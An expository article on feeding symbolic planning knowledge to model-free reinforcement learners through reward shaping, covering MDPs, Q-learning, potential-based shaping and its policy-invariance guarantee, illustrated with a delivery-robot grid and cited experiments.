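# Symbolic planning knowledge as reward bias in safe model-free reinforcement learning

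## What does a planner know that a trial-and-error learner does not?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves its behaviour by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. Symbolic planning is an older branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works without trying actions, using a written model of what each action requires and changes to search for a sequence that leads from the present situation to a goal. As Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl note in *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL* (2026), researchers have been giving learners this kind of knowledge for more than two decades. One way is to give the agent extra reward for making progress along a plan. Any reward that comes from prior knowledge rather than from the environment is a reward bias. It can make learning much faster, but it does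 not necessarily make the agent safe, and the planning knowledge may be wrong.

### A task with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot on a grid earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 for every other move. It can reach the goal in four moves through a corridor that robots must not enter, perhaps because people work there, or in ten moves by a permitted route. The reward doesn't reflect the prohibition, because the robot earns the same 1 by either route.

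The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (here, the robot's position), a set of actions (the four directions), the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action. Model-free reinforcement learning looks for a good policy from experience, without a model of how the environment responds.

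What the agent tries to maximise is the expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

A reward on the first move is not discounted, so a reward on the fourth move is multiplied by $\gamma^3$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the corridor is worth $0.95^3 = 0.857$ and the permitted route $0.95^9 = 0.630$. (Some calculations, including one of Murphy's own illustrations, multiply by $\gamma$ once more, which lowers both values but doesn't change their order.) One can read the discount as a 5% chance at each step that the episode ends. With $\gamma = 1$, both routes would be worth 1, so the robot prefers the corridor only because of discounting.

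The value of a state under a policy, $V_\pi(s)$, is the expected return from that state when the agent follows the policy. The Q-value, $Q_\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return from first taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state, and $Q^*$ denotes its Q-values. At the robot's starting cell, $Q^*$ for the first move into the corridor is 0.857. If the robot can step back, $Q^*$ for the first move along the permitted route is $0.95^5 = 0.774$, because the best continuation is to turn round and take the corridor, which makes six moves in total. Staying on the permitted route would return only 0.630. The optimal policy for this MDP therefore breaks the rule from every cell where doubling back is quicker, so better learning would not stop the robot from breaking it.

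### Learning from reward alone

Q-learning, the model-free method that recurs most often in this literature, keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after every move. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, the update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the table entry moves. The term in brackets is the reward just observed plus the discounted best estimate at the next state, minus the entry's previous value.

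Suppose every entry starts at 0, $\eta = 0.5$, and the robot, after much wandering, stands one cell from the goal. It steps forward and earns 1. The episode ends there, so there is no future value to add, and the entry for that step becomes $0 + 0.5 \times (1 + 0 - 0) = 0.5$. The rest of the table stays at 0. On a later trip, the robot steps into this same cell from the one before it. That step earns nothing, but it leads to a cell whose best entry is now 0.5, so its entry becomes $0.5 \times (0.95 \times 0.5) = 0.2375$.

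The agent also needs a rule for choosing actions while the table's estimates are still inaccurate. If it always took the action with the highest entry, it might never learn whether another action is better. The simplest remedy is $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks an action at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the one with the highest entry. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and four directions, the robot makes the move with the highest entry 92.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time.

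As Murphy explains, tabular Q-learning is guaranteed to converge to $Q^*$ if the learning rates shrink suitably and the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. The second condition is a problem for safety because it requires the robot to keep entering the forbidden corridor, which its owners want it never to do.

### Why a rare reward slows learning

The robot's reward is sparse, meaning it is zero for almost all states and actions. Until the robot first reaches the goal, every update leaves its value estimates at zero.

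The robot's first difficulty is finding the goal by chance. If it picks directions at random, the probability that its first four moves trace the corridor route is 1 in $4^4$, or 1 in 256. The probability that its first ten moves trace the permitted route is 1 in $4^{10}$, or roughly one in a million. Allowing for detours raises both probabilities, but the shorter route should remain more likely. So the robot will very probably discover the forbidden corridor route first, and $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration will then steer it back there on most moves. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent with a small $\varepsilon$ is unlikely to find a long, specific path in reasonable time and may settle into familiar behaviour that earns no reward.

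Subgoals can make a distant reward easier to find. According to *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the chance of stumbling on a rewarding trajectory falls exponentially with its length, and setting a subgoal every $K$ steps shortens the top-level problem from $T$ decisions to $T/K$. If the robot has a subgoal halfway along the permitted route, it faces two searches with odds of 1 in 1,024 each instead of one at 1 in 1,048,576. Placing that subgoal requires knowing where halfway is, which a planner can supply.

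The second difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which earlier moves deserve credit once the robot has arrived. Murphy works through a corridor of three cells with a terminal state at either end, a reward of 1 at the bottom, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 1$. After the first successful episode, only the last move has a positive entry, which is 1. After the second, the entry for the move before it is 0.9, and after the third, the entry for the first move is 0.81. Value moves back one cell per episode. On the delivery robot's permitted route, the entry for the first move would stay at 0 until the tenth arrival. Variants that pass a reward back over several steps at once shorten this wait.

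*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) finds, in a mathematical analysis, that a target that is hard to hit in space slows learning more than a delayed reward does. When the target is hard to hit, small differences in starting conditions can lengthen learning exponentially, and the effect grows with the number of spatial dimensions. When the reward is merely delayed, the agent first learns to reach the target and then improves its path, and this second phase converges exponentially fast however many time steps the task has. If this carries over to grids and mazes, prior knowledge helps most by getting the learner to the goal the first few times. The two difficulties are harder to separate in a maze, however, because a longer route both delays the reward and makes the goal harder to reach by random movement.

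### Planning with symbols

A planner avoids the search by trial because someone has written down how the world works. The classic form of such a model comes from *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a technical note on a planner for a mobile robot that pushed boxes between rooms. Nilsson and Fikes described each action by an operator with a name, preconditions and effects. For example, the operator for pushing an object from one place to another requires that the object and the robot both be at the first place. The effects are a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete. Most facts about a room stay the same when a robot moves, and stating them all for every action would be impractical, so Nilsson and Fikes listed only what changes and assumed that the rest still holds.

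Planners today mostly read the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which keeps this scheme. As *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, a symbolic state $s$ is the set of propositions that are true. An action is executable if $s$ contains all its positive preconditions and none of its negative ones, and it leads to

$$s' = (s - \mathit{eff}^-) \cup \mathit{eff}^+$$

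where $\mathit{eff}^-$ is what the action makes false and $\mathit{eff}^+$ what it makes true.

Suppose the delivery robot's permitted route runs through a lobby and then a door into the goal room. The operator *go from lobby to goal* has two preconditions, *robot at lobby* and *door open*. It deletes *robot at lobby* and adds *robot at goal*. Applying it to the state {*robot at lobby*, *door open*} gives {*door open*, *robot at goal*}. The door is still open because the operator neither adds nor deletes *door open*. If the door is shut, the operator does not apply, and the planner has to include an earlier action that opens it. A symbolic plan is a chain of such steps from the initial state to the goal, here *go from depot to lobby* followed by *go from lobby to goal*.

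The planner finds this route from a few lines of text, before the robot moves. It can also respect the prohibition on entering the corridor without extra computation, because a planner with no operator for entering it cannot produce a plan that does. The learner would need roughly a million random attempts to find the same route, and nothing would then lead it to favor that route over others.

The plan's two steps stand for ten moves, though, and it does not specify any of them. Nilsson and Fikes already separated the operator, which the planner uses, from the routine that drives the robot, and in their system people had to program the routines. A planner that only counts steps also ignores distance. If the model included the corridor, the plan *depot to corridor, corridor to goal* would also have two steps, and the planner would rank a route of four moves and a route of ten equally.

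To use a plan, a learner must be able to tell which step it has reached. It does this with an abstraction map, a function that assigns each detailed state of the environment to a symbolic state. For the delivery robot, this map is a table that assigns every cell of the lobby to *robot at lobby*. For a robot arm, Oswald and colleagues compute the proposition "gripper at block" by checking that the horizontal distance between the two is below a threshold and that the gripper is higher than the block. The preconditions for grasping are then that the gripper is at the block, its fingers are open, and it is not already holding something. Actions need a map too, and *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) requires every symbolic action to correspond to at least one action the agent can take, since otherwise a rule could recommend something impossible.

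Some symbols depend on more than the agent's current position. *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Illanes, Yan and colleagues, 2019) uses an office grid in which an agent fetches coffee and mail. The agent's current cell does not show whether it is carrying coffee, because that depends on where it has been. The learner therefore needs a memory of its progress through the plan as well as its position, or the task is no longer Markov.

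### What each side lacks

Yu, Ye and Zhuo (2023) write in *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* that reinforcement learning often needs more experience than is feasible to collect, while planning depends heavily on the accuracy of its model.

In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recall that when their planner controlled the robot Shakey, the state after an action often differed from the one the planner had expected. Sometimes the model was at fault and sometimes the motors. They added a monitor that checked after each step whether the conditions for the rest of the plan still held. If they did not, it repeated steps or called for a new plan. The monitor helps when an action fails visibly, but it helps much less when the model omits a route or contains a false precondition, because the planner will use the same faulty model the next time.

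Later systems that combined planners with learners mostly assumed a fixed and accurate symbolic model, and *SCALAR* (2026) lists several examples from 2018 to 2020. In SCALAR, a large language model drafts the operators, and the system corrects them during training by comparing them with the agent's experience.

A trial-and-error learner can need a great deal of experience. Oswald and colleagues trained a standard algorithm for 10 million steps in a maze of two small rooms, where the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Even with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, the algorithm solved only about 89% of the test mazes. Ten million steps are easy to run in simulation, but on a physical robot they take time and cause wear. Some also do irreversible damage, because a robot that releases or grasps at the wrong moment may drop or break what it is handling.

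### Passing the knowledge on

A designer can give a model-free learner planning knowledge in three main ways. The first is to change the rewards, so that the learner earns some reward for progress along the plan before it reaches the goal. Some added rewards can make a bad policy score highest, but potential-based shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The second is to restrict the learner's actions, most strictly with a shield, which removes or replaces any action that could lead to a breach of a safety rule. The third is to split the task into subtasks, with the planner choosing the next subgoal and the learner working out how to reach it. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this third method in a loop. The planner computes a path through the symbolic states and passes the first intermediate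 goal to the low-level learner. Anything a monitor detects along the way is fed back into the planner's model.

All of these methods trade learning speed against the agent's freedom to choose, as an early experiment by Illanes and colleagues shows. They first trained an agent in separate skills, such as "get coffee" or "go to the office", and then gave it new tasks. One version carried out a single plan, skill by skill. It did well almost at once and then stopped improving, probably because the best order for fetching the coffee and the mail depends on where the agent starts, and a single plan fixes the order without accounting for distances. Versions that received reward for completing a plan but were free to choose any skill needed up to ten times as many training steps to catch up. The version that performed best could choose only skills that advanced some valid ordering of the plan. It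 had an adequate model and skills trained beforehand, which may not be available in a real task.

The delivery robot faces the same trade-off. Suppose the author of the planning model forgot another permitted route, which is eight moves long and worth $0.95^7 = 0.698$. If the robot is confined to the plan's steps, it will never find this route and will keep earning 0.630. If it only gets extra reward for following the plan, it may still find the better route, but it could also enter the corridor, because the extra reward doesn't prevent that.

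## Which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

Extra reward for progress can change which behaviour is best, because the agent may be able to make the same progress repeatedly. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent trained to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal and no punishment for riding away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts that the agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. It collected reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

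The delivery robot would do the same. Suppose it earns 0.3 each time it enters the lobby. A robot at the lobby's edge can step in and out repeatedly, earning 0.3 on every second move. With $\gamma = 0.95$, this loop is worth $0.3/(1-0.95^2) = 3.08$, while a delivery is worth at most 1, so the optimal policy for the new rewards never delivers anything.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested a bonus of this kind on 9×9 grids crossed by a line of wall or lava with a single opening. They trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method that directly adjusts the action probabilities of a neural network. An agent received a bonus whenever its straight-line distance to the goal shrank and no penalty when the distance grew. By their calculation, moving back and forth for ever between two neighbouring cells is worth about 2.0, roughly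 as much as reaching the goal. None of the 20 agents trained this way learned the task, and almost every episode under the final policy contained a loop.

Giving the bonus only once stops the accumulation, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time milestone bonus can still change which trajectory is preferable. If the robot enters the lobby on its fifth move, a single bonus of 0.3 adds $0.3 \times 0.95^4 = 0.244$ to the permitted route. This raises the route's value from 0.630 to 0.875, just above the corridor's 0.857. The robot's owners would welcome this change, but a bonus of 0.25 would be too small to produce it, and a bonus for a milestone on a bad route could change the optimal policy just as easily.

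### The form that cancels

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of added reward that avoids the problem whatever the numbers are. The designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising the state is. On every move from $s$ to $s'$ the agent then receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

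Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, a property called policy invariance. This method scores each state with a function called the potential. The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a sufficiently higher potential and loses reward when it moves back. The potential need not be accurate. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) states that it can be any bounded function of the state.

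The reason is that nearly all of the added reward cancels. Over three moves, the discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)] + [\gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The same happens over any number of moves $N$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

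If the task goes on for ever, $\gamma^N$ shrinks to zero and the first term vanishes. If the task ends in a state whose potential is zero, the term is zero at once. What remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent starts and not on anything it does. So for every policy $\pi$, writing $V'$ and $Q'$ for values under the shaped reward,

$$V'_\pi(s) = V_\pi(s) - \Phi(s), \qquad Q'_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

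Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action available in a state, so the order of the actions does not change. Klassen notes that because the equations hold for every policy, a policy that was nearly optimal before shaping is equally close to optimal afterwards.

The delivery robot illustrates this when every cell outside the lobby, including the start and the corridor, has a potential of 0.2, every lobby cell has 0.6, and the goal has 0. On the permitted route, the first four moves each receive a shaping reward of $0.95 \times 0.2 - 0.2 = -0.01$. The fifth, into the lobby, receives $0.95 \times 0.6 - 0.2 = 0.37$. The next four, inside the lobby, receive $-0.03$ each, and the last, into the goal, receives $-0.6$ in addition to the ordinary reward of 1. The discounted shaping rewards sum to exactly $-0.2$. The corridor route has three moves at $-0.01$ and a last one at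 $-0.2$, which also sum to $-0.2$ after discounting. The corridor route's value therefore falls from 0.857 to 0.657 and the permitted route's from 0.630 to 0.430, so the gap between them remains 0.227.

The agent no longer gains by stepping in and out of the lobby. Entering adds 0.37 to its reward and leaving subtracts 0.41, so each round trip loses 0.0195 after discounting. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that single moves around a loop may well earn shaping reward, but looping gives no advantage because the discounted total is the same for every policy. The common claim that a loop earns no shaping reward at all is therefore an overstatement.

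The corridor is still the best route, though, and no choice of potential could change that. Under policy invariance, a designer's mistakes in the potential can't change which policy is best, but the potential also can't correct mistakes in the task's original reward.

### What the converse rules out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the task, the only other change to the rewards on transitions that is sure to preserve the optimal policies is multiplying all rewards by a positive constant. Any other added reward would make a worse policy look best in some task.

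Leaving out the discount factor $\gamma$ can change the best policy. Suppose a designer uses $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ and gives the lobby a potential of 2. A robot standing in the lobby next to the goal gets $1 - 2 = -1$ for finishing and 0 for each move into the wall, so its best policy is to stay. With $\gamma$ restored, each wasted move gives $0.95 \times 2 - 2 = -0.1$, for a discounted total of $-2$ if the robot stays forever, so finishing at $-1$ is better. With a potential of 0.6, the robot would finish even without $\gamma$, since $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$ is more than 0. But to know that 0.6 is small enough, the designer has to know the size of the goal reward, which is the kind of knowledge the proviso concerns.

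*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) states more generally that, in a task that never ends, an added reward of any form leaves the best policy unchanged if its expected value is the same for every state and action. Meeting this condition requires the transition probabilities, which a model-free learner doesn't have.

So the converse does not make every other bonus harmful, and researchers have found wider safe classes by putting conditions on the bonus or on the learner. Bahrpeyma describes two methods. Once the agent has earned a bonus, Generalized Reward Matching (2024) subtracts all of it again before the episode ends. Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (2025) uses the learner's value estimates to correct any bonus that would rank a worse action above a better one. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, it kept the benefit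 of an exploration bonus, while earlier potential-style corrections did no better than learning without the bonus. Its guarantee assumes that the learner settles on stable policies, which is a stronger condition than the original theorem places on the learner.

### Episodes that end

The cancellation leaves the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, and in a task that ends, the agent's actions determine the final state $s_N$. Grześ shows that this term can change the best policy, using an example with two exits. One exit has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with potential 0, the agent gets $1000\gamma$ at the first exit and $100 + 10\gamma$ at the second. With $\gamma = 0.95$, these are 950 and 109.5, so the agent prefers the exit with no real reward, as it does for every $\gamma$ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

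Grześ solves this by setting the potential of every terminal state to zero, so the exits are worth 0 and 100 again. The shaping reward on the final move then subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up, as the robot's final $-0.6$ did. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward on the final move, but this only shifts the problem one state back, because the agent keeps the potential of the state just before the exit.

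Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy in a task that ends. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, observe that adding $c$ to every reward is equivalent to shaping with the constant potential $c/(\gamma-1)$. This leaves the best policy unchanged if the task never ends. If the task does end, the terminal state would need the same potential, but its potential must be zero. For example, if the delivery robot received 0.1 for every move, it could collect $0.1/0.05 = 2$ by never arriving, compared with 1.23 by taking the corridor.

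Time limits are harder to settle. Training programs usually stop an episode after a fixed number of moves, wherever the agent is. Grześ treats the state where the episode stops as terminal for that trajectory and sets its potential to zero, but the same state keeps its usual potential whenever the agent passes through it. Müller and Kudenko adopt this rule. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the potential at the time limit and accept the leftover term, which is the final state's potential multiplied by $\gamma^N$ after $N$ moves. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a limit of 324 steps, $\gamma^N$ is about 0.04, so the comparison between two policies shifts by at most 8% of the largest potential. The error grows as episodes get shorter. If the delivery robot had a limit of 20 moves, waiting in the lobby until time ran out would earn it an extra $0.95^{20} \times 0.6 = 0.215$.

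Zeroing the potential creates its own problem when potentials are negative, such as when the designer uses minus the distance to the goal. The agent then receives a positive reward for whatever state it is in when the time limit ends the episode. In one of Müller and Kudenko's grid tasks, some runs got stuck returning to the state where an earlier episode had been cut off.

The right convention probably depends on whether the limit is part of the task. If it is, nothing after it counts, and Grześ's derivation applies directly. If the limit only interrupts training, many learners still add an estimate of the last state's future value. In a shaped task, that estimate already has the last state's $\Phi$ subtracted from it, so the shaping reward for the final move must include that state's usual potential for the two to cancel.

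### Shaping as a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that, for a tabular learner, shaping has the same effect as a well-chosen starting table. The paper compares two Q-learners. One receives shaping rewards and starts with the table $Q_0(s,a)$. The other receives no shaping rewards and starts with $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is the shaping potential. If both go through the same experiences, every update changes their tables by the same amount.

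One move shows why. Let the shaped robot start with zeros everywhere and a learning rate of 0.5. When it steps into the lobby, its entry becomes $0.5 \times (0.37 + 0 - 0) = 0.185$. The unshaped robot starts with 0.2 outside the lobby and 0.6 inside, and its entry becomes $0.2 + 0.5 \times (0.95 \times 0.6 - 0.2) = 0.385$. Both entries rose by 0.185, and they still differ by the potential of 0.2. For the general case, one writes out the error term of the second learner,

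$$r + \gamma \max_{a'}[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')] - [Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)]$$

and takes $\Phi(s')$ out of the maximum, which is possible because it does not depend on $a'$. The result is the first learner's error term, shaping reward included, and by induction the two tables never drift apart.

The two learners also behave alike if they choose actions only by the differences between Q-values within a state. Greedy, $\varepsilon$-greedy and softmax selection all do this; softmax gives actions with higher Q-values a higher probability. Wiewiora therefore advised setting the initial Q-values in the table for small discrete tasks and leaving the rewards alone. The equivalence also explains the terminal rule, because no reward can follow a terminal state, so its value must start at zero and stay there.

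One cannot simply set a neural network's value estimate for each state, because changing one estimate changes others. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the equivalence holds for such learners, and *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the equivalence's conditions unrealistically strict. Shaping remains a practical way to supply initial value estimates in deep reinforcement learning.

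Wiewiora also used the result to warn that, in tasks where the agent has to reach a goal, starting values that are too low can make the search take exponentially long. With optimistic values, the search time is polynomial in the number of states and actions if the environment is deterministic. A poorly chosen potential can therefore slow learning even though the optimal policy doesn't change.

### Potentials that depend on actions or change over time

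A potential over states can mark the lobby as promising, but it can't recommend an action such as going left. Bahrpeyma describes an extension from 2003 in which the potential also depends on the action. With $F = \gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$, the sum cancels as before but leaves $-\Phi(s_0,a_0)$, which depends on the agent's first action. Each learned Q-value is then too low by $\Phi(s,a)$. Suppose a designer recommends the permitted route by giving its first move a potential of 0.2 and the corridor's first move 0. The true values, 0.774 and 0.857, become 0.574 and 0.857, so the recommendation acts as a penalty if the robot simply picks the higher value. The robot has to add $\Phi(s,a)$ back before it chooses, so the method is sound only if the advice enters the choice of action as well as the reward.

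The potential may also change during training. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that policy invariance survives if the shaping reward uses the potential in force at each moment,

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s)$$

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving its potential throughout training. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* uses the agent's current value estimates as the potential. According to Khabibullaev and Dandekar, this improved learning in some environments and worsened it in others.

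In Bahrpeyma's statement of the theorem, the potentials must be bounded, or zero at the end of an episode, and the learner must have the value of each one when it uses it. The second condition is easy to violate in deep reinforcement learning, where learners store moves and train on them again. Suppose the designer raises the lobby's potential from 0.6 to 0.8, and the program recomputes only the arrival half of each stored reward, leaving the departure half as recorded. Entering the lobby now adds $0.95 \times 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.56$, while leaving still subtracts 0.41. A round trip gains 0.17 after discounting, so the robot goes back to circling, as the bicycle did. Recomputing both halves with the new potential avoids this, but the learner then faces a slightly different problem after every revision.

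When a potential depends on something besides the environment's state, such as the learner's own estimates, invariance holds only over states that include this information. Bahrpeyma cautions against reading this invariance as a result about the original task. A potential that follows progress through a fixed plan is easier to handle because the plan step can be added to the state.

### The same guarantee with different results

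Policy invariance guarantees that the optimal policies stay the same, but not how soon a learner finds one or what it does in the meantime. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this by giving the same PPO agent two potentials with the same guarantee. One was the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other was the negative of the shortest path length around obstacles. Both were scaled to equal $-1$ at the start. The results below are for the lava grid, with ten runs per condition. The score is the average success rate over training, from 0 to 1, and deaths are the share of episodes in the first 500,000 steps that ended in lava. The agent saw only the 7×7 or 5×5 square of cells around itself.

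| Added reward | Score, 7×7 | Score, 5×5 | Deaths, 7×7 | Deaths, 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 | 22.5% | 18.7% |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 53.3% | 58.2% |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 28.9% | 43.0% |
| Bonus without cancellation | 0.00 | not tested | 7.7% | not tested |

The shortest-path potential helped because the unshaped agent's main trouble was finding the opening in the lava, and this potential leads through it. The straight-line potential often points at the lava instead and gave no detectable benefit. The shortest-path potential's advantage over no shaping is borderline with the larger view ($p = 0.0499$) and clearer with the smaller one ($p = 0.007$). The experiments covered two small tasks with one set of PPO settings, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other tasks or settings.

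The deaths matter more for a report on safety, and they result from the terminal rule. Both potentials are negative everywhere except at terminal states, where they must be zero, so stepping into lava, which is terminal, earns an immediate shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, under the straight-line potential, that reward is about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never optimal, but an agent early in training hasn't learned that. The agents with the faulty bonus died least often, presumably because they spent their time going back and forth.

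The theorem also does not guarantee that a neural network converges. It compares exact expected returns, whereas a network learns approximately, from noisy samples. In these experiments, PPO also rescaled its rewards during training, which the proof does not cover. Bahrpeyma cites two results about learning speed, both much narrower than the invariance theorem. In a 2003 analysis, Laud and DeJong argued that shaping helps by reducing the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. In 2022, Gupta and colleagues proved that certain shaped rewards reduce the amount of experience one exploration method needs.

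### Size and offset

Klassen notes that the ideal potential $\Phi$ would be the optimal value function $V^*$, since every optimal move would then earn exactly 0 and every other move would earn less. Müller and Kudenko found that on a 25×25 grid, Q-learning with this potential improved quickly when the Q-values started at 0, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they started at $-1$ or $1$.

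Their explanation looks at the first update. If all entries start at $Q_{\text{init}}$, the entry for a move rises only if its shaped reward $R'$ satisfies

$$R' > (1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{init}}$$

If the entries start at 0, the threshold is 0. The delivery robot's aimless moves outside the lobby earn $-0.01$, so their entries fall and the robot tries something else. Starting at $-1$ lowers the threshold to $-0.05$, so the entries for the same moves rise and the robot keeps repeating whichever it tried first. If the entries start too high, even those for good moves fall, and the robot has to try everything.

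They propose adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. Adding $b/(\gamma-1)$ changes each reward by $b$, and setting $b = (1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}} - r$ removes the mismatch, where $r$ is the ordinary reward for a move that does not reach the goal. For the robot that starts at $-1$, the constant is 1. Aimless moves then receive a reward of $-0.06$, which is below the threshold.

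Scaling the potential does not solve the same problem. When the goal gives 1, other moves give 0 and the table starts at 0, all potentials have to lie between 0 and 1. Above 1, the step into the goal has a negative shaped reward, so the learner's first arrival teaches it to avoid the goal. A potential that grows in fine steps can also penalize real progress. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a move from a state with potential 0.6 has to raise the potential by more than 0.032 to get a positive shaped reward. Müller and Kudenko instead use a potential that grows exponentially, so that the required improvement is the same everywhere.

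In their grid experiments with a reward only at the goal, they tried starting values of $-1$, 0 and 1, and for each, only the matching offset led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. When every step carried a penalty of 1, the matching offset was again the only one that helped, but some runs failed entirely. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a table that starts at 0, cancelling that penalty means lowering all potentials by 20, which creates a very large reward for ending an episode anywhere. This was the task in which runs got stuck at the time limit. They also tested a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network instead of a table. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley with a penalty of 1 per step, the offset $b = 1$ that cancels the penalty gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole and receives a reward of 1 per step, offsets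 of zero or below sped up learning, and positive ones kept performance close to zero.

Adding an offset to the potential did not fix PPO's failures in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid, which has a wall and gives the agent a 5×5 view. With the shortest-path potential, 3 of 10 runs went round in loops and never learned, although all 10 unshaped runs did learn. Negative potentials seemed to be the cause, because they give a small positive reward for every move spent standing still, and in the failed runs an episode that timed out collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal. But when they added 1 to the potential, so that standing still gave a negative reward, 2 of 10 runs still never learned, and the average score was still well below the unshaped agent's (0.61 against 0.94). This does not contradict Müller and Kudenko's derivation, which concerns the first updates of Q-values,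 because PPO does not use Q-values. The cause of the loops is still unknown. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest that an agent with a small view may be unable to estimate values that depend on its position in the whole grid, or that the rescaling of rewards causes the loops, but they tested neither explanation.

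## How is a symbolic plan turned into a reward?

Potential-based shaping needs a number for every state, which can simply be how many steps of a plan the agent has completed. Grześ and Kudenko (2008) tested this idea in *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, using a maze of 13 by 18 cells with two halls and five rooms (A to E) that contain six flags (A to F). An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal cell in room D and receives a reward proportional to the number of flags collected. All other moves earn no reward.

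### From operators to potentials

The designer first writes the operators, and this maze needs only two. *Move* requires the robot to be in an area next to its destination. It deletes the robot's old location and adds the new one. *Take* requires the robot and a flag to be in the same area. It deletes the flag's location and adds the fact that the robot has taken the flag. The designer also lists which areas connect, where each flag is, and the goal, which is for the robot to be in room D with all six flags.

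A planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Grześ and Kudenko used Graphplan, a standard program for STRIPS problems, and obtained a plan of 16 actions. Applying these actions one after another in the symbolic model gives 17 abstract states, numbered 0 to 16. Each consists of the robot's area and the flags it holds. Some of them are:

| Plan step | Area | Flags held |
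|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hall A | none |
| 1 | Hall B | none |
| 2 | Room C | none |
| 3 | Room C | C |
| 4 | Room E | C |
| 6 | Room E | C, E, F |
| 11 | Hall B | B, C, E, F |
| 16 | Room D | all six |

The potential of a detailed state $s$ is the plan step of the abstract state it belongs to,

$$\Phi(s) = \mathit{step}(f_{abs}(s))$$

where $f_{abs}$ is the abstraction map. The agent receives the usual $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ on top of the ordinary reward. (A workshop version of the paper by Grześ and Kudenko prints this formula with $s$ and $s'$ exchanged, which would penalize progress.) With $\gamma = 0.99$, picking up flag C raises the potential from 2 to 3 and earns $0.99 \times 3 - 2 = 0.97$. Walking around room C afterwards costs 0.03 per move.

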